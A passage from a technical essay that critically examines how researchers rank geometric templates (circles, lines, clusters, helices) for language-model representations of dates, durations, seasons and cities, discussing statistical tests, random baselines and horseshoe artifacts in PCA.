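The evidence is much stronger for durations and frequencies than for the other two tasks. For durations, the logarithmic line beats the plain line by 1.08, and both need only one dimension. It also beats its closest rival, the logarithmic semicircle, by 0.60, even though the semicircle's extra dimension gives it an advantage on stress. For frequencies, it beats the semicircle by 1.55. The logarithmic line came first on both tasks in all seven bootstrapped models, with leads of at least 0.42 for durations and 1.21 for frequencies. Tiblias and colleagues caution that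 the durations and frequencies in their prompts are spaced roughly logarithmically, so the compression may come from the data set and not from the model.

For dates, the circle's typical error is 32 per cent of a typical distance, and the semicircle's is 34 per cent. The circle leads the line by 0.41, which is less than the 0.69 that an extra dimension can provide. The semicircle is a fairer comparison because it also lies on a plane, and the circle leads it by only 0.12. The step circle's score is even closer to the circle's, but that matters less because both templates describe a loop. For events, the semicircle leads the line by 0.18, so the evidence that the century bends into a U is also weak.

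Agreement between models strengthens the result for dates. The circle had the highest bootstrap score in all seven models, though its lead over the runner-up was at most 0.23 and as small as 0.02. The seven results are not independent, because three pairs are versions of the same model and all seven models were given the same prompts. For each of the four tasks in the table, the Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters also had the same winning shape under cross-validation. The circle's scores for dates in these three models were 2.502, 2.483 and 2.909.

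Some of these scores may rest on very few sentences. Tiblias and colleagues wrote 1,992 date prompts, 3,000 duration prompts and 2,000 event prompts, and from each set kept up to 500 that the model answered correctly. They state that every model had at least 500 correct answers on every task, but some of the accuracies they report imply far fewer. The 8-billion-parameter Llama answered 9 per cent of the duration prompts correctly, or about 270. The base versions of Llama-3.2-3B and gemma-2-2b answered 1 per cent of the event prompts correctly, or about 20. These two are the only models in which the semicircle didn't win on events, and cross-validation and bootstrapping gave different winners for them. Twenty sentences are too few to show how a model arranges the events of a century, so these exceptions hardly count against the semicircle.

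### How narrow margins become significant

Tiblias and colleagues tested the rankings in two stages. The first, the *Friedman test*, ranks the seven templates from best to worst within each resample and averages each template's ranks. If the templates were equally good, every average would be close to 4. The test calculates how likely averages at least as uneven as those observed would be if the order in each resample were random. A small probability, conventionally below 0.05, is evidence that at least one template ranks consistently higher or lower than the others, but it doesn't identify which one.

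The *Nemenyi test* then compares the templates in pairs, with a threshold high enough to allow for the many comparisons. At the usual 5 per cent level, two of the seven templates differ significantly if their average ranks are farther apart than

2.949 × √(7 × 8 / 6N)

where N is the number of scores for each template. For the 50 scores that cross-validation gives for one model, the threshold is 1.27. If the same two templates always come first and second, their average ranks can differ by at most 1. The test therefore can't separate them, even if one beats the other all 50 times. For 500 resamples, the threshold falls to 0.40, and a template needs to win only slightly more than 70 per cent of the time.

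Consistent with this, Tiblias and colleagues found that the top-ranked template on most tasks was statistically indistinguishable from those ranked second to fourth after cross-validation. Every task had a clear winner after 500 resamples, except the one about warm and cold months.

The extra resamples made the average ranks more precise, but they contained no new sentences. For dates in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the circle leads the step circle by 0.057, with standard errors of 0.004 and 0.005. If these are the usual standard errors of an average over 500 resamples, the individual scores have standard deviations of about 0.09 and 0.11, both larger than the lead. Yet the lead is about nine times their combined standard error. Drawing 5,000 resamples from the same sentences would shrink the standard errors by another two thirds. Both tests also treat the resamples as independent, but any two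 of them share many sentences.

A significant result of this kind shows that one template reliably outranks another on this collection of sentences. One can judge whether the lead would hold on a new collection by calculating it separately in each resample and seeing how often it disappears. Ranks also don't reflect the size of a lead, so the tests treat the leads of 1.55 for frequencies and 0.06 for events (over the logarithmic semicircle) alike.

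### Cities, and a change of question

The same method works for labels with more than one number. Tiblias and colleagues wrote 2,000 prompts that each say which cities three people live in and ask who lives closest to one of them. For example, one prompt asks who lives closest to Luke in Boston when the other two people live in Toronto and Cancún. Besides the two globe templates, which measure distances straight through the Earth (the sphere) or along its surface, they built a flat map and a cylinder. The flat map treats latitude and longitude as coordinates on a sheet, so places just east and just west of the 180th meridian are at opposite edges. The cylinder joins those edges, but its meridians don't meet at the poles as they do on a globe.

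| Model | Flat map | Cylinder | Surface distance | Sphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 1.931 | 2.071 | 2.118 | 2.285 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1.768 | 1.906 | 1.975 | 2.135 |
| gemma-2-2b-it | 1.947 | 2.070 | 2.073 | 2.248 |

These scores come from the last token of the city where the person in the question lives, which is Boston in the example. The sphere fits best in all three models. It beats the flat map by 0.30 to 0.37, but that comparison is not decisive because moving from two dimensions to three can add 0.41, for the reason given above. The sphere also beats the cylinder, which occupies three dimensions too, by about 0.2 in each model. This is better evidence that the representations reflect the roundness of the Earth, but the researchers give no standard errors for these scores, so the evidence rests on the agreement among the models.

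Tiblias and colleagues also kept the sentences the same and changed the question. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, when the question is which of three people did something first, the representations of the dates at the last token of the prompt form a circle. When the question is who did it in a particular season, or in a warm or cold month, the representations at that token fall into separate groups. Their suggested explanation is that the model rearranges the dates to suit the answer required.

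But the label changes along with the question, from a date to one of four seasons, and this alone could change which template fits best. A stricter comparison would fit both sets of labels to both sets of prompts. If the model really rearranges the dates, the calendar circle should fit worse after a question about seasons than after a question about who was first.

### One shape or several

Tiblias and colleagues propose that the scores may be close because a model holds several equally valid arrangements of the same items and uses different ones in different contexts. If so, searching for a single best shape would be a mistake. They recommend treating the lack of a clear winner as a sign that the list of templates needs additions, perhaps including combinations of shapes.

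Close scores alone don't establish this, because one shape can score well on several templates. Suppose the representations of dates spaced evenly through the year formed a perfect flat circle, with no noise and no other information. SMDS could still fit the semicircle template by squashing the circle into an oval twice as long as it is wide, which would score about 2.05. We should therefore expect a semicircle score of about 2 from a circle alone.

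In five of the seven bootstrapped models, the semicircle scored above 2.05, the value expected if the dates were evenly spread around a flat circle. In the base version of gemma-2-2b it reached 2.741. Noise should lower the score, so the dates in these models seem to have some structure that a flat circle lacks. This could be a second arrangement, as Tiblias and colleagues suggest, a ripple in the circle, or a separate direction for each month, which would let a linear map bend the year into many shapes. However, the dates may not be evenly spread, since questions about who was first may favour dates early in the year, so the result needs further tests before it can be treated as a finding.

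### How good could a score be?

The circle's typical error of 32 per cent for dates may arise because the dates lie on a circle that the other details of each sentence obscure, or because they lie on some other shape. Stress can't distinguish between these explanations, because it doesn't show how well the correct template would have scored.

Neuroscientists who use RSA address this with a *noise ceiling*, an estimate of the highest score a perfect template could reach. Each participant in a brain study provides a distance table, and noise makes the tables differ. Correlating each participant's table with the average of everyone else's gives a low estimate of the ceiling, because that average is noisy. Including the participant in the average gives a high estimate, because the average then contains some of the participant's own noise. A template that scores between the two estimates explains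 about as much as the data allow.

In a language model, the noise comes from the rest of the sentence, since there are no participants and the same sentence always produces the same representation. A researcher can therefore split the sentences at random into two halves and make a distance table from each. Suppose the two tables correlate at 0.64. If their noise is independent, the true shape should correlate with each table at about √0.64 = 0.8. A template that reaches 0.78 then leaves little to explain, while one that reaches 0.5 is missing something, even if it scores higher than every rival.

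RSA also lets researchers resample the items. If they resample only the sentences about twelve animals, the result applies only to those twelve. Resampling the animals too shows whether the ranking of the templates would hold for other animals. If researchers draw the same animal twice, the distance between the two copies is zero, so they leave that pair out. They don't need to resample the months, because the data already include all twelve.

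For the durations, however, Tiblias and colleagues used only about 35 expressions, so each appears about 14 times in 500 sentences. A held-out sentence with "3 weeks" almost always has counterparts in the training set, and the projection can learn where that expression belongs without learning anything about durations in general. A harder test would be to leave out every sentence with "3 weeks" and check whether the expression still lands between two weeks and one month. SMDS allows this if the data are divided by label instead of by sentence.

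RSA doesn't learn a map, so it can't stretch the representations to fit the template, but it may miss a shape that occupies only a few directions.

### Weighing fit against complexity

A template with more freedom, such as the chain, can fit more data, and stress has no penalty for this.

Kemp and Tenenbaum (2008), in *The discovery of structural form*, developed a method that weighs fit against simplicity. They distinguish a form, such as a chain, a ring, a tree or a partition into groups, from a structure, which is one particular arrangement of the items in that form. Given data D, they look for the form F and structure S with the highest probability:

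P(S, F | D) ∝ P(D | S) × P(S | F) × P(F)

The first factor is the fit, or how probable the data would be if the structure were correct. The second is the probability of the structure within its form, and the third is the initial probability of the form. As Holyoak explains in *Induction as model selection* (2008), a commentary on the work, the second factor favors simplicity in two ways. The method gives a lower probability to structures with more nodes, and a flexible form divides its probability among more structures. For example, every chain is a special case of a grid, so there are more grids than chains, and a chain scores higher if both fit equally well.

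The four seasons can form 12 different chains but only 3 different rings, because a ring has no first item. If each form divides its probability equally among its arrangements, each ring starts with a probability of 1/3 and each chain with 1/12. To outscore the best ring, a chain would have to make the data more than four times as probable as that ring does.

A complex shape can overtake a simpler one as data accumulate. Suppose a tree of animals has extra nodes that lower its log-probability by 6 units compared with a set of clusters, while each known feature of the animals raises it by 0.1 units on average relative to the clusters. The tree then scores higher only when there are more than 60 features. Holyoak reports a shift of this kind in Kemp and Tenenbaum's results, from disconnected clusters of animals to a tree as the number of features grew. Their method also found a chain in the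 votes of Supreme Court justices and a partition into cliques in friendships among prisoners.

Kemp and Tenenbaum's method searches for the arrangement as well as the form, so it doesn't need labels that put the items in order. With SMDS, the researcher supplies the order of the months and can only test how well it fits. If Kemp and Tenenbaum's method found a ring with the months in calendar order, that order would be evidence because the researcher hadn't supplied it.

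Applying the method to a language model would require a realistic estimate of how much separate evidence the numbers in a representation provide, because they are not independent. If each of the 3,072 numbers counted as an independent feature, a complex form's advantage of 0.1 units per number would add up to about 307 units and far outweigh a penalty of 6. The method would then favour complex forms almost as readily as a score with no penalty.

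Lake, Lawrence and Tenenbaum note that the method finds intuitive forms, such as a ring for colours, but considers only the forms it is given in advance. Every ranking of templates has this limit. Holyoak contrasts this with Kepler, who tried a circle and then an oval for the orbit of Mars before he arrived at the ellipse. A ranking limited to circles and ovals would still have picked one of them, even though neither was correct.

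## How the choice of templates and labels decides the finding

A template can score best for reasons that have little to do with the network. The list of templates may omit the right shape, or it may include one that scores well even on random points. Tiblias and colleagues published appendix tables detailed enough to estimate the size of several such effects.

### When the right shape is not on the list

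A ranking always has a top entry, even when every shape on the list is wrong. Suppose the dates of the year formed a perfect circle, but the researcher had left both circle templates off the list. The semicircle would rank first with a score of about 2.05, well ahead of the line at about 1.34, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the dates lie on a curve with two ends. The semicircle's score would even be higher than the 1.985 it earned for historical events in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

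Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that SMDS tests proposed shapes instead of discovering new ones and that its value depends on how many shapes the researcher considers. The current software from UKP Lab offers a longer list, including a spiral, a torus and a Klein bottle (a closed surface with no inside). But its search still prints a "Best matching shape" and can't report that none of the shapes fits. Running the example code in the package description from top to bottom gives a best shape for random numbers with random labels. The description includes a warning that an average score can't show whether one shape is statistically better than another, and offers the Friedman and Nemenyi tests for this purpose. Those tests compare the listed shapes only with one another, so they don't help when every listed shape is wrong.

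### Numbers on a helix

Several of the listed shapes can each partly fit a model's representations of whole numbers. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) gave the model GPT-J the numbers from 0 to 360 and examined its representations after the first layer. From 0 to 99, the first principal component rose in a nearly straight line. The representations also contained strong patterns that repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers.

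To account for both, they modelled the representation of a number a as

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)]

where the periods T are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and C is a table of weights fitted to the data. The first entry rises steadily and each later pair goes round a circle, much as someone climbing a spiral staircase goes up and round at once. The choice of 100 was partly an assumption. That period was prominent in the data, but Kantamneni and Tegmark distrusted slow patterns in general and included this one partly because people count in tens.

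If numbers lay exactly on this helix, SMDS would give perfect scores to competing shapes. One linear map could pick out the steadily rising entry, so a line would fit. Another could pick out the pair of entries with period 100, so a circle would fit the same labels once they were divided by 100. Changing the labels would also change the finding, even though the network stayed the same. With the last digit as the label, the numbers would form a ring of ten, and with "odd" and "even" they would form two clusters.

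Kantamneni and Tegmark compared the helix with other shapes by testing how well each could replace the real representation. They ran GPT-J on an addition problem with the wrong first number, replaced the representation of that number with a fitted approximation of the right one, and measured how much this raised the model's internal score for the right answer. The actual representation of the right number raised it by 8.34 at the best layer. The helix raised it by 7.21, the circles without the line by 6.83, and a polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to work for every arrangement.

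The comparison also included an alternative with no particular shape, built from the leading principal components of the representations. It scored only 6.13 on addition but did better than the helix on three of the five other tasks.

| Task | Principal components | Helix |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing by 5 and dropping the remainder | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| Multiplying by 1.5 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| Solving x − a = 0 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

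Kantamneni and Tegmark infer that the representations may have structure that the helix misses. Researchers who compare templates could borrow their use of a baseline that assumes no shape, because it can reveal that every shape on the list is inadequate. However, it would not have revealed the problem with the two perfect scores on an exact helix. To find that problem, researchers have to notice that the templates are compatible and test a combination of them.

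### Searching without a list

Another remedy is to let the data suggest the shape. Lake, Lawrence and Tenenbaum (2018), in *The Emergence of Organizing Structure in Conceptual Representation*, replaced Kemp and Tenenbaum's fixed list of forms with a search over all possible graphs. Each graph gathers similar items into groups and joins some of the groups with links. The search looks for the graph S with the highest value of

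log P(D | S) − β × (number of links)

The first term is high when linked items have similar features. The second subtracts β for each link, which favors graphs with fewer links. With β at 6, the value used for most of the data sets, an extra link improves the score only if it makes the data at least about 400 times as probable. Closing a chain into a ring adds one link, so a ring has to meet this threshold to score higher than the chain.

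The search had no ring template, but it arranged 14 colours in a ring using people's similarity ratings. It arranged 13 Supreme Court justices from liberal to conservative, as Kemp and Tenenbaum's method had, with a few irregular links among the conservatives. For 33 animals it found a structure that was mostly a tree, with extra links that placed the aquatic mammals near the fish and penguins. Lake and colleagues also tested it on artificial data with known structures. It recovered a ring of trees, a shape few researchers would think to include in a list of templates, in all ten runs.

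However, the search also favors some structures over others. It never recovered a chain exactly, because merging the two items at each end into one group used fewer links. It also requires every group to contain an item, so it can't place an empty node for "mammal" above the individual species. The result also depends on β, and Lake and colleagues know of no general procedure for choosing it. For a set of 50 mammals, a β of 8 produced a graph much like a tree, while a β of 1 produced one that was hard to interpret. Both graphs predicted people's reasoning about animals well, with correlations on two sets of judgments of 0.89 and 0.91 for the higher β, and 0.94 and 0.87 for the lower one. Whether a tree appeared therefore depended on the researcher's choice of β, and the judgments didn't clearly favor the tree.

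The method also accepts a table of similarities, so one could apply it to the centroids of the months in a language model. It converts the table into artificial features (2,000 in the published work). Since each feature adds to the first term while the penalty per link stays the same, using more features allows a denser graph. A ring that appeared across a wide range of feature counts and penalties would be better evidence than one that appeared at a single setting.

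### Four labels can fit almost anything

When Tiblias and colleagues asked which of three people did something in a given season, six of their seven templates fitted extremely well. These are the bootstrap scores of four of the templates for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct:

| Template | Score | Gap to cluster | Gap expected from four equidistant groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster | 6.846 | | |
| Semicircle | 6.550 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
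| Circle by chord | 6.515 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Line | 6.310 | 0.54 | 0.69 |

Even the line has a typical error of only 4 per cent of a typical distance, whereas the winning circle's error on the date task was 32 per cent. Taken at face value, the table would mean that the seasons form both an excellent line and an excellent circle.

This happens because there are only four labels. As with the twelve month centroids, a linear map can move the season centroids to any positions unless they lie in one plane. If the sentences about each season are also close together, every realizable template will fit well. A high score therefore shows only that the model separates the four seasons.

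The differences between the scores are a little more informative. A map that stretches the centroids also stretches the scatter of sentences around them, so templates that need more stretching should score lower. The last column of the table gives the differences expected if the network held four equidistant groups with the same small scatter in every direction. The observed differences are of similar size, so the cluster template's top score is believable. By the same calculation, the circle template would have scored highest if the arrangement of the groups had been flatter, with a third direction less than about three quarters as wide as the other two. But the differences depend on the scatter as well as the centroids, and they are small compared with scores above 6.

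Results for parts of the day are similar. When the question was who did something in the morning or the evening, the cluster template scored 6.979 and the circle template 6.937 in the same model. Clusters came first on both tasks in all seven bootstrapped models, but a lead of 0.04 would be weak evidence for clusters over a circle.

A stricter test leaves out every sentence about one season, fits the map to the other three and then checks where the missing season lands. If autumn is missing and the template is the circle, the map learns to send winter to (1, 0), spring to (0, 1) and summer to (−1, 0). If the network's seasons form a square, autumn will land correctly at (0, −1). If they are equidistant, the map can't distinguish autumn from the average of the other three, so autumn will land at about (0, 0.33), on the wrong side of the centre. The ordinary test, which trains on all four seasons,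 can't reliably separate these two networks because both fit the circle well.

Holding out a label doesn't work for the cluster template. A group that is equally far from all the others differs from them along its own direction, which the map can't learn from sentences about the other groups. Testing whether groups are equidistant requires measuring the distances between them without a learned map.

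### Templates that cannot reach a perfect score

The seventh template in the season task, the circle by steps, scored 2.916 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Across both four-label tasks and all seven bootstrapped models, it scored between 2.83 and 3.05, while the other templates scored at least 5.9. From these scores alone, a reader might conclude that counting steps round a ring describes the seasons badly.

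The score reflects the template. No four points can have the step circle's distances, so MDS replaces them with a square. Its diagonals have the correct length of 2, but its sides are 1.41 instead of 1. If a network matched this square exactly, each of the four sides would have a squared error of 0.17, for a total of 0.686. The squared template distances add up to 12, so the stress would be 0.057 and the score 2.86.

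The models scored almost exactly this. Their slightly higher scores are expected because regression makes projected distances too short. Shrinking the square by 3 per cent would raise the score to 3.05. Because the linear map can turn any four tight groups into the square, a network with a perfect ring and one with four equidistant clusters would both score about 2.86.

The limit matters less when other errors are larger. With hundreds of dates, the limit rises above 3, but the step circle scored between 1.84 and 2.35.

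The globe template that measures distances along the Earth's surface has the same problem. Even if cities were spread evenly over the whole globe and a network reproduced the globe perfectly, this template would have a stress of about 0.026. In the actual results, its stress was 0.018 to 0.021 higher than the straight-line template's, so the unrealizable distances can account for the whole difference. The result therefore doesn't show whether the models represent the distance between cities as a path over the surface or a straight line through the Earth.

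A researcher can find this limit before looking at any network by calculating the stress between a template's distances and the distances between its MDS coordinates. If the stress isn't close to zero, the researcher can use a realizable version of the shape, such as the chord circle, or report the score alongside the limit.

### What random points score

Even realizable templates differ in how well they fit points with no structure. Most pairs of points on a circle are fairly far apart, at similar distances, while a line has many short distances and a few long ones. Points that are all roughly the same distance apart therefore fit a circle better than a line.

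One can work out the size of this effect. If every fitted distance had the same value, and that value were the best possible one, the stress would be

S = 1 − (average distance)² / (average squared distance)

where the averages are over the template's distances. For many labels spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, the average distance is 1/3 and the average squared distance is 1/6, so S is 1/3 and the score is 1.10. For the chord circle the score is 1.66.

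Many points on a line or a plane can't all be the same distance apart, so a random cloud is a more realistic baseline. The cloud in the next table has the same proportions as the template's coordinates and is scaled to fit as well as possible. The table compares the scores of both baselines with those of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the time-of-day task, in which the question is who most recently did something.

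| Template | All distances equal | Random cloud | Actual score | Actual score minus random cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle by chord | 1.66 | 1.01 | 1.210 | 0.20 |
| Circle by steps | 1.39 | 0.94 | 1.138 | 0.20 |
| Semicircle | 1.27 | 0.75 | 0.963 | 0.21 |
| Line | 1.10 | 0.55 | 0.720 | 0.17 |

The four templates rank in the same order in every column of scores. The circle ranks first, as it should for times of day, but it also ranks first when the points are random. Each template's score is better than its score on random points by about the same amount, so the scores give almost no reason to prefer the circle.

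The circle came first in all seven bootstrapped models, but this agreement doesn't strengthen the result, because the circle's advantage comes from the template and every model shares it. More resampling doesn't correct for this. The Friedman and Nemenyi tests rank the raw scores, so an advantage that recurs in every resample makes the ranking look more certain.

These results don't show that the models lack a ring for the time of day, since Tiblias and colleagues found one at the token of the time itself. Some models may have a faint ring even at the last token of the prompt. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the circle beats the random cloud by 0.12 and the line barely beats it, as expected from a faint ring. In gemma-2-2b-it, the line beats the random cloud by more than the circle does, 0.31 compared with 0.17.

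Tiblias and colleagues did run a control with shuffled labels. For each task, they took the template that had won, assigned the labels to sentences at random and repeated the fit. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, beside the scores calculated for a random cloud:

| Task | Template | Shuffled labels | Random cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Circle by chord | 0.995 | 1.01 |
| Time of day | Circle by chord | 0.987 | 1.01 |
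| Seasons | Cluster | 0.998 | 1.01 |
| Parts of the day | Cluster | 0.961 | 1.01 |
| Events | Semicircle | 0.722 | 0.75 |
| Frequencies | Logarithmic line | 0.523 | 0.55 |
| Durations | Logarithmic line | 0.513 | 0.55 |
| Warm or cold month | Cluster | 0.376 | 0.38 |

Tiblias and colleagues take the low scores as evidence that SMDS doesn't impose a shape on data that lack one. This is fair for most tasks, since the real labels usually score far higher. But the shuffled scores are not zero, and they depend strongly on the template. A circle scores nearly 0.5 higher than a line by chance alone. Since they shuffled the labels only for the winning templates, their control doesn't show what the losing ones would have scored by chance. The random cloud is only an approximate substitute, as shuffled scores in the other two models were generally lower. In gemma-2-2b-it, for example, the circle scored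 0.806 on shuffled dates.

The remedy for unequal baselines is to shuffle the labels for every template, preferably many times, and to report how far each template's real score exceeds its own shuffled score. In the main results for durations, the logarithmic line scored 0.60 higher than the logarithmic semicircle, even though a random cloud scores about 0.2 higher on a semicircle than on a line. The evidence for a straight shape is therefore stronger than the raw scores suggest.

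For dates, by contrast, subtracting the random-cloud baselines removes the circle's lead. The circle beat the semicircle by 0.12 and the line by 0.41 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but on a random cloud of points it would lead by 0.26 and 0.46. The raw ranking is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the year as a closed loop. The corrected result is not enough to reject a ring, though, because the random cloud assumes evenly spread dates and the subtraction is only a rough correction when the points fit fairly well.

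### How the labels are numbered

The chord circle scored zero for warm and cold months, probably because the labels 0 and 1 are the same point on the circle. Every template distance is then zero, so the stress formula would divide by zero, and the reported score is probably a placeholder. Labels of 0 and 0.5 would have put the two groups on opposite sides of the circle, and the chord circle would have tied with the other six templates.

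Tiblias and colleagues explain the ties by noting that any shape can model two clusters, because two items have no order to get wrong. They recommend simpler probes for features with only two values.

The season task may also have had a numbering problem. If the software scales labels so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, the circle template would put those two seasons at the same point and become a triangle. We can't tell from the published scores whether this happened. A linear map can merge two of four groups as easily as it can arrange them in a square, so a score of 6.5 is possible either way. Printing the template's distance table before fitting would reveal both errors.

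The choice of values matters as much as their scale. The list of durations shows why Tiblias and colleagues were cautious about the logarithmic compression they found. Of its 35 expressions, 19 are for a month or less, and these take up 2 per cent of a linear scale but almost half of a logarithmic one. Any network that clearly distinguishes two days from two weeks will therefore fit the logarithmic scale better.

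A network could score well on the logarithmic line without representing logarithms. One that recorded only the order of the durations, and spaced them equally from shortest to longest, would score about 4, well above the 2.94 that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct achieved. This is because the expressions have 28 different lengths, and their ranks have a correlation of 0.99 with their logarithms. The result for durations is therefore good evidence of a straight, ordered arrangement, but it doesn't establish logarithmic spacing.

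A list of durations that rose in equal steps from one month to four years could separate the two explanations. A network that recorded only their order would then fit the plain line, while one that compressed them logarithmically would still fit the logarithmic line. Researchers could also add a template based on order alone and compare all three.

### Too few dimensions

Tiblias and colleagues used three dimensions, which can hold at most four equidistant clusters. If a network represented the twelve months as perfectly equidistant, their most even arrangement in three dimensions would be at the twelve corners of an icosahedron, a solid with twenty triangular faces. This arrangement would score only about 2.8 even at the best scale, while a perfect ring of months has no such limit on its score.

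Searching in too few dimensions can also make a circle win when the representations actually form four clusters. Suppose a network represented the seasons as four tight, equidistant groups, and a researcher searched in two dimensions, as in the example from UKP Lab. A linear map could place the groups at the corners of a square, which fits the circle template perfectly. The cluster template could score no more than about 3.6, because four points on a plane can't all be the same distance apart. The software would therefore name the circle as the best match.

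Tiblias and colleagues checked the effect of this choice by repeating their fits with two, three, four, five and ten dimensions. The scores hardly changed for most templates, except the cluster template. They write that its stress increases with the number of dimensions, but their explanation, that m dimensions can hold at most m + 1 equidistant groups, implies that extra dimensions should reduce the stress and raise the score. They recommend using the same number of dimensions for every template so that comparisons are consistent, but this still penalises the cluster template, the only one that needs more dimensions.

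This penalty could hide month clusters in the date task. The cluster template scored only about 0.5 there, but it treated every date as a separate group, so it required 16 January to be as far from 17 January as from 16 July. Few people would expect a model to represent dates that way. The model might more plausibly have twelve clusters, one for each month, and the low score is not evidence for or against this. To test it, one would label the sentences by month and measure the distances between the month centroids without a learned map, because such a map could also fit twelve tight groups to almost any other shape.

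## Circles and arches that appear without a circular variable

Earlier studies found that language models represent the years of the twentieth century along a U-shaped curve, even though the years run in a line and don't repeat. Ordered items often form this shape when they become less similar the further apart they are in the sequence. Statisticians call the pattern a *horseshoe*. Its ends can curl so far inwards that it looks like a ring, so a researcher who sees a curve has to rule out a plain ordered sequence before calling it a cycle.

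### Why an ordered sequence plots as an arch

Suppose items are evenly spaced along a line, at positions x from 0 to 1, and the dot product of two items' representations depends only on the distance between the items, shrinking as that distance grows. Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average representation from each one, then finds the eigenvectors of the matrix of dot products between the results.

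Multiplying a list of numbers by this table replaces each number with a weighted sum of itself and the numbers around it. If the list is a wave, cos(kx), the two neighbours at a distance h on either side of x contribute

cos k(x − h) + cos k(x + h) = 2 cos(kh) cos(kx)

This is the original wave times a factor that is the same for every x, so the wave is an eigenvector. The factor is largest for slow waves, because a slow wave hardly changes between neighbours, while the neighbouring values of a fast wave cancel out. The leading components are therefore the slowest waves that fit on the line. Subtracting the average rules out a constant, so the slowest wave left is cos(πx), which falls from one end of the line to the other. The next is cos(2πx), which falls and then rises. The exact frequencies depend on how the similarity fades with distance, because points near the ends are missing neighbours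 on one side.

Because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, an item whose first coordinate is u has a second coordinate of 2u² − 1, apart from the scale of each axis. The two components therefore form a parabola when plotted against each other. Taken in order, the items go down one arm and up the other, although the property that orders them never reverses direction.

Because a ring has no ends, a wave can start anywhere on it, as long as it fits around a whole number of times. Each frequency therefore gives both a sine and a cosine, with equal eigenvalues, and plotting the slowest pair against each other gives a circle. On a line, the ends fix where each wave starts, so each frequency appears only once and the eigenvalues fall steadily.

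The cosines are exact under the Pythagorean rule from the discussion of trees, where the steps are at right angles and the squared distance between two items equals the number of steps between them. Four items in a row then have eigenvalues of 1.71, 0.5 and 0.29. Their first two coordinates are (0.85, 0.35), (0.35, −0.35), (−0.35, −0.35) and (−0.85, 0.35), which form a small arch. With twelve items, the three largest eigenvalues are 14.7, 3.7 and 1.7, and the first two components account for 77 per cent of the spread. In a high-dimensional space, a random walk with unrelated steps produces almost the same arch, because its steps are nearly perpendicular to one another.

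### Politicians on a horseshoe

Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, worked out the theory for votes in the United States House of Representatives. They took the 401 members who had voted on at least 90 per cent of 669 roll calls in 2005, and measured the distance between two members as roughly the share of roll calls on which those members disagreed. They trusted small distances more than large ones, so they replaced each distance d with 1 − e^(−d), which grows more slowly as d increases. MDS then produced two horseshoes, one for each party.

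In Diaconis and colleagues' model of a single party, members are evenly spaced along a straight line from left to right. Each bill cuts the line at a random point, and members on one side vote yes while those on the other vote no. The chance that two members disagree therefore equals the distance between them. When the researchers double-centred the table of transformed distances, the two leading components were approximately sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½)), with eigenvalues of about 0.07 and 0.02.

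The simple cosines would have frequencies of 3.14 and 6.28. Since the first wave's frequency is 3.67, which is larger than 3.14, it passes its peak shortly before each end of the line, and the tips of the horseshoe turn slightly inwards. For this reason, Diaconis and colleagues reject the common claim that the second component is a quadratic function of the first, which is an idealisation.

The tips of the horseshoe turn in further when similarity falls faster with distance. In the model, similarity falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) over the whole line, and the gap between the tips is 97 per cent of the horseshoe's width. If similarity fell by the same factor over a tenth of the line, the gap would be only 47 per cent of the width, and the first eigenvalue would be 1.24 times the second. A reader could mistake that plot for a ring with a few items missing.

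The order of the members along each curve is informative. It mostly agreed with ratings by the campaign group Americans for Democratic Action, which scores members on 20 selected votes, though MDS separated two groups of relatively liberal Republicans with similar ratings. But the model gives no reason to believe that the far left and the far right are approaching each other.

### Phantom oscillations

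Neuroscientists meet the same problem in recordings that change smoothly over time. *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) showed that PCA yields oscillating components for signals that are smooth, or that are shifted copies of one another, even if nothing in them oscillates. Dyer and Kording (2023) comment on this result in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*. In a smooth signal, values at nearby moments are similar, so the covariance between two moments depends mainly on how far apart they are, and the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are approximately waves. Two such waves plotted against each other trace an arch or a loop that looks like a meaningful trajectory.

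With a few lines of code, the blogger Konstantin (2012) drew 50 random numbers, repeated each one five times to make a vector of 250 entries, and made 1,000 copies, each shifted by a random amount. PCA of the copies gives sine and cosine waves, though the original vector has no periodic pattern. The shift wraps around from the end of the vector to its start, so the copies do lie on a loop, but it would be a mistake to read the waves as a property of the random numbers.

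Clustering can produce waves too. *On the clustering behavior of sliding windows* (2025) explains why the averages of clustered stretches of a time series were sine waves in an earlier experiment. It also finds cases in which one can predict how the stretches will cluster without seeing the data.

Quite different data can also have the same principal components. Dyer and Kording illustrate this with a single round cloud, a mixture of several clouds and a line drawing of a dinosaur. They also cite evidence that jPCA, a more specialised variant designed to find rotating activity in the brain, finds rotations that don't exist.

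### Curves that come from the training text

A language model's curves may arise the same way, from word statistics instead of votes. Karkada and colleagues start from older models such as word2vec, in which the dot product of two words approximates how much more often they occur near each other than chance would predict. If that excess depends only on the interval between two dates, the table of dot products has the form that produces waves. They credit Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli with a similar result from 2019, in which the hidden representations of a linear network trained on artificial data from a repeating lattice formed a circle.

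In English Wikipedia (2.72 billion words after cleaning), Karkada and colleagues found that the excess falls off roughly exponentially with the interval between months and between years. They then derived a closed loop for the months, made of sine and cosine pairs that complete a whole number of cycles a year. For the years they derived an open curve, whose waves need not complete a whole number of cycles between the first year and the last.

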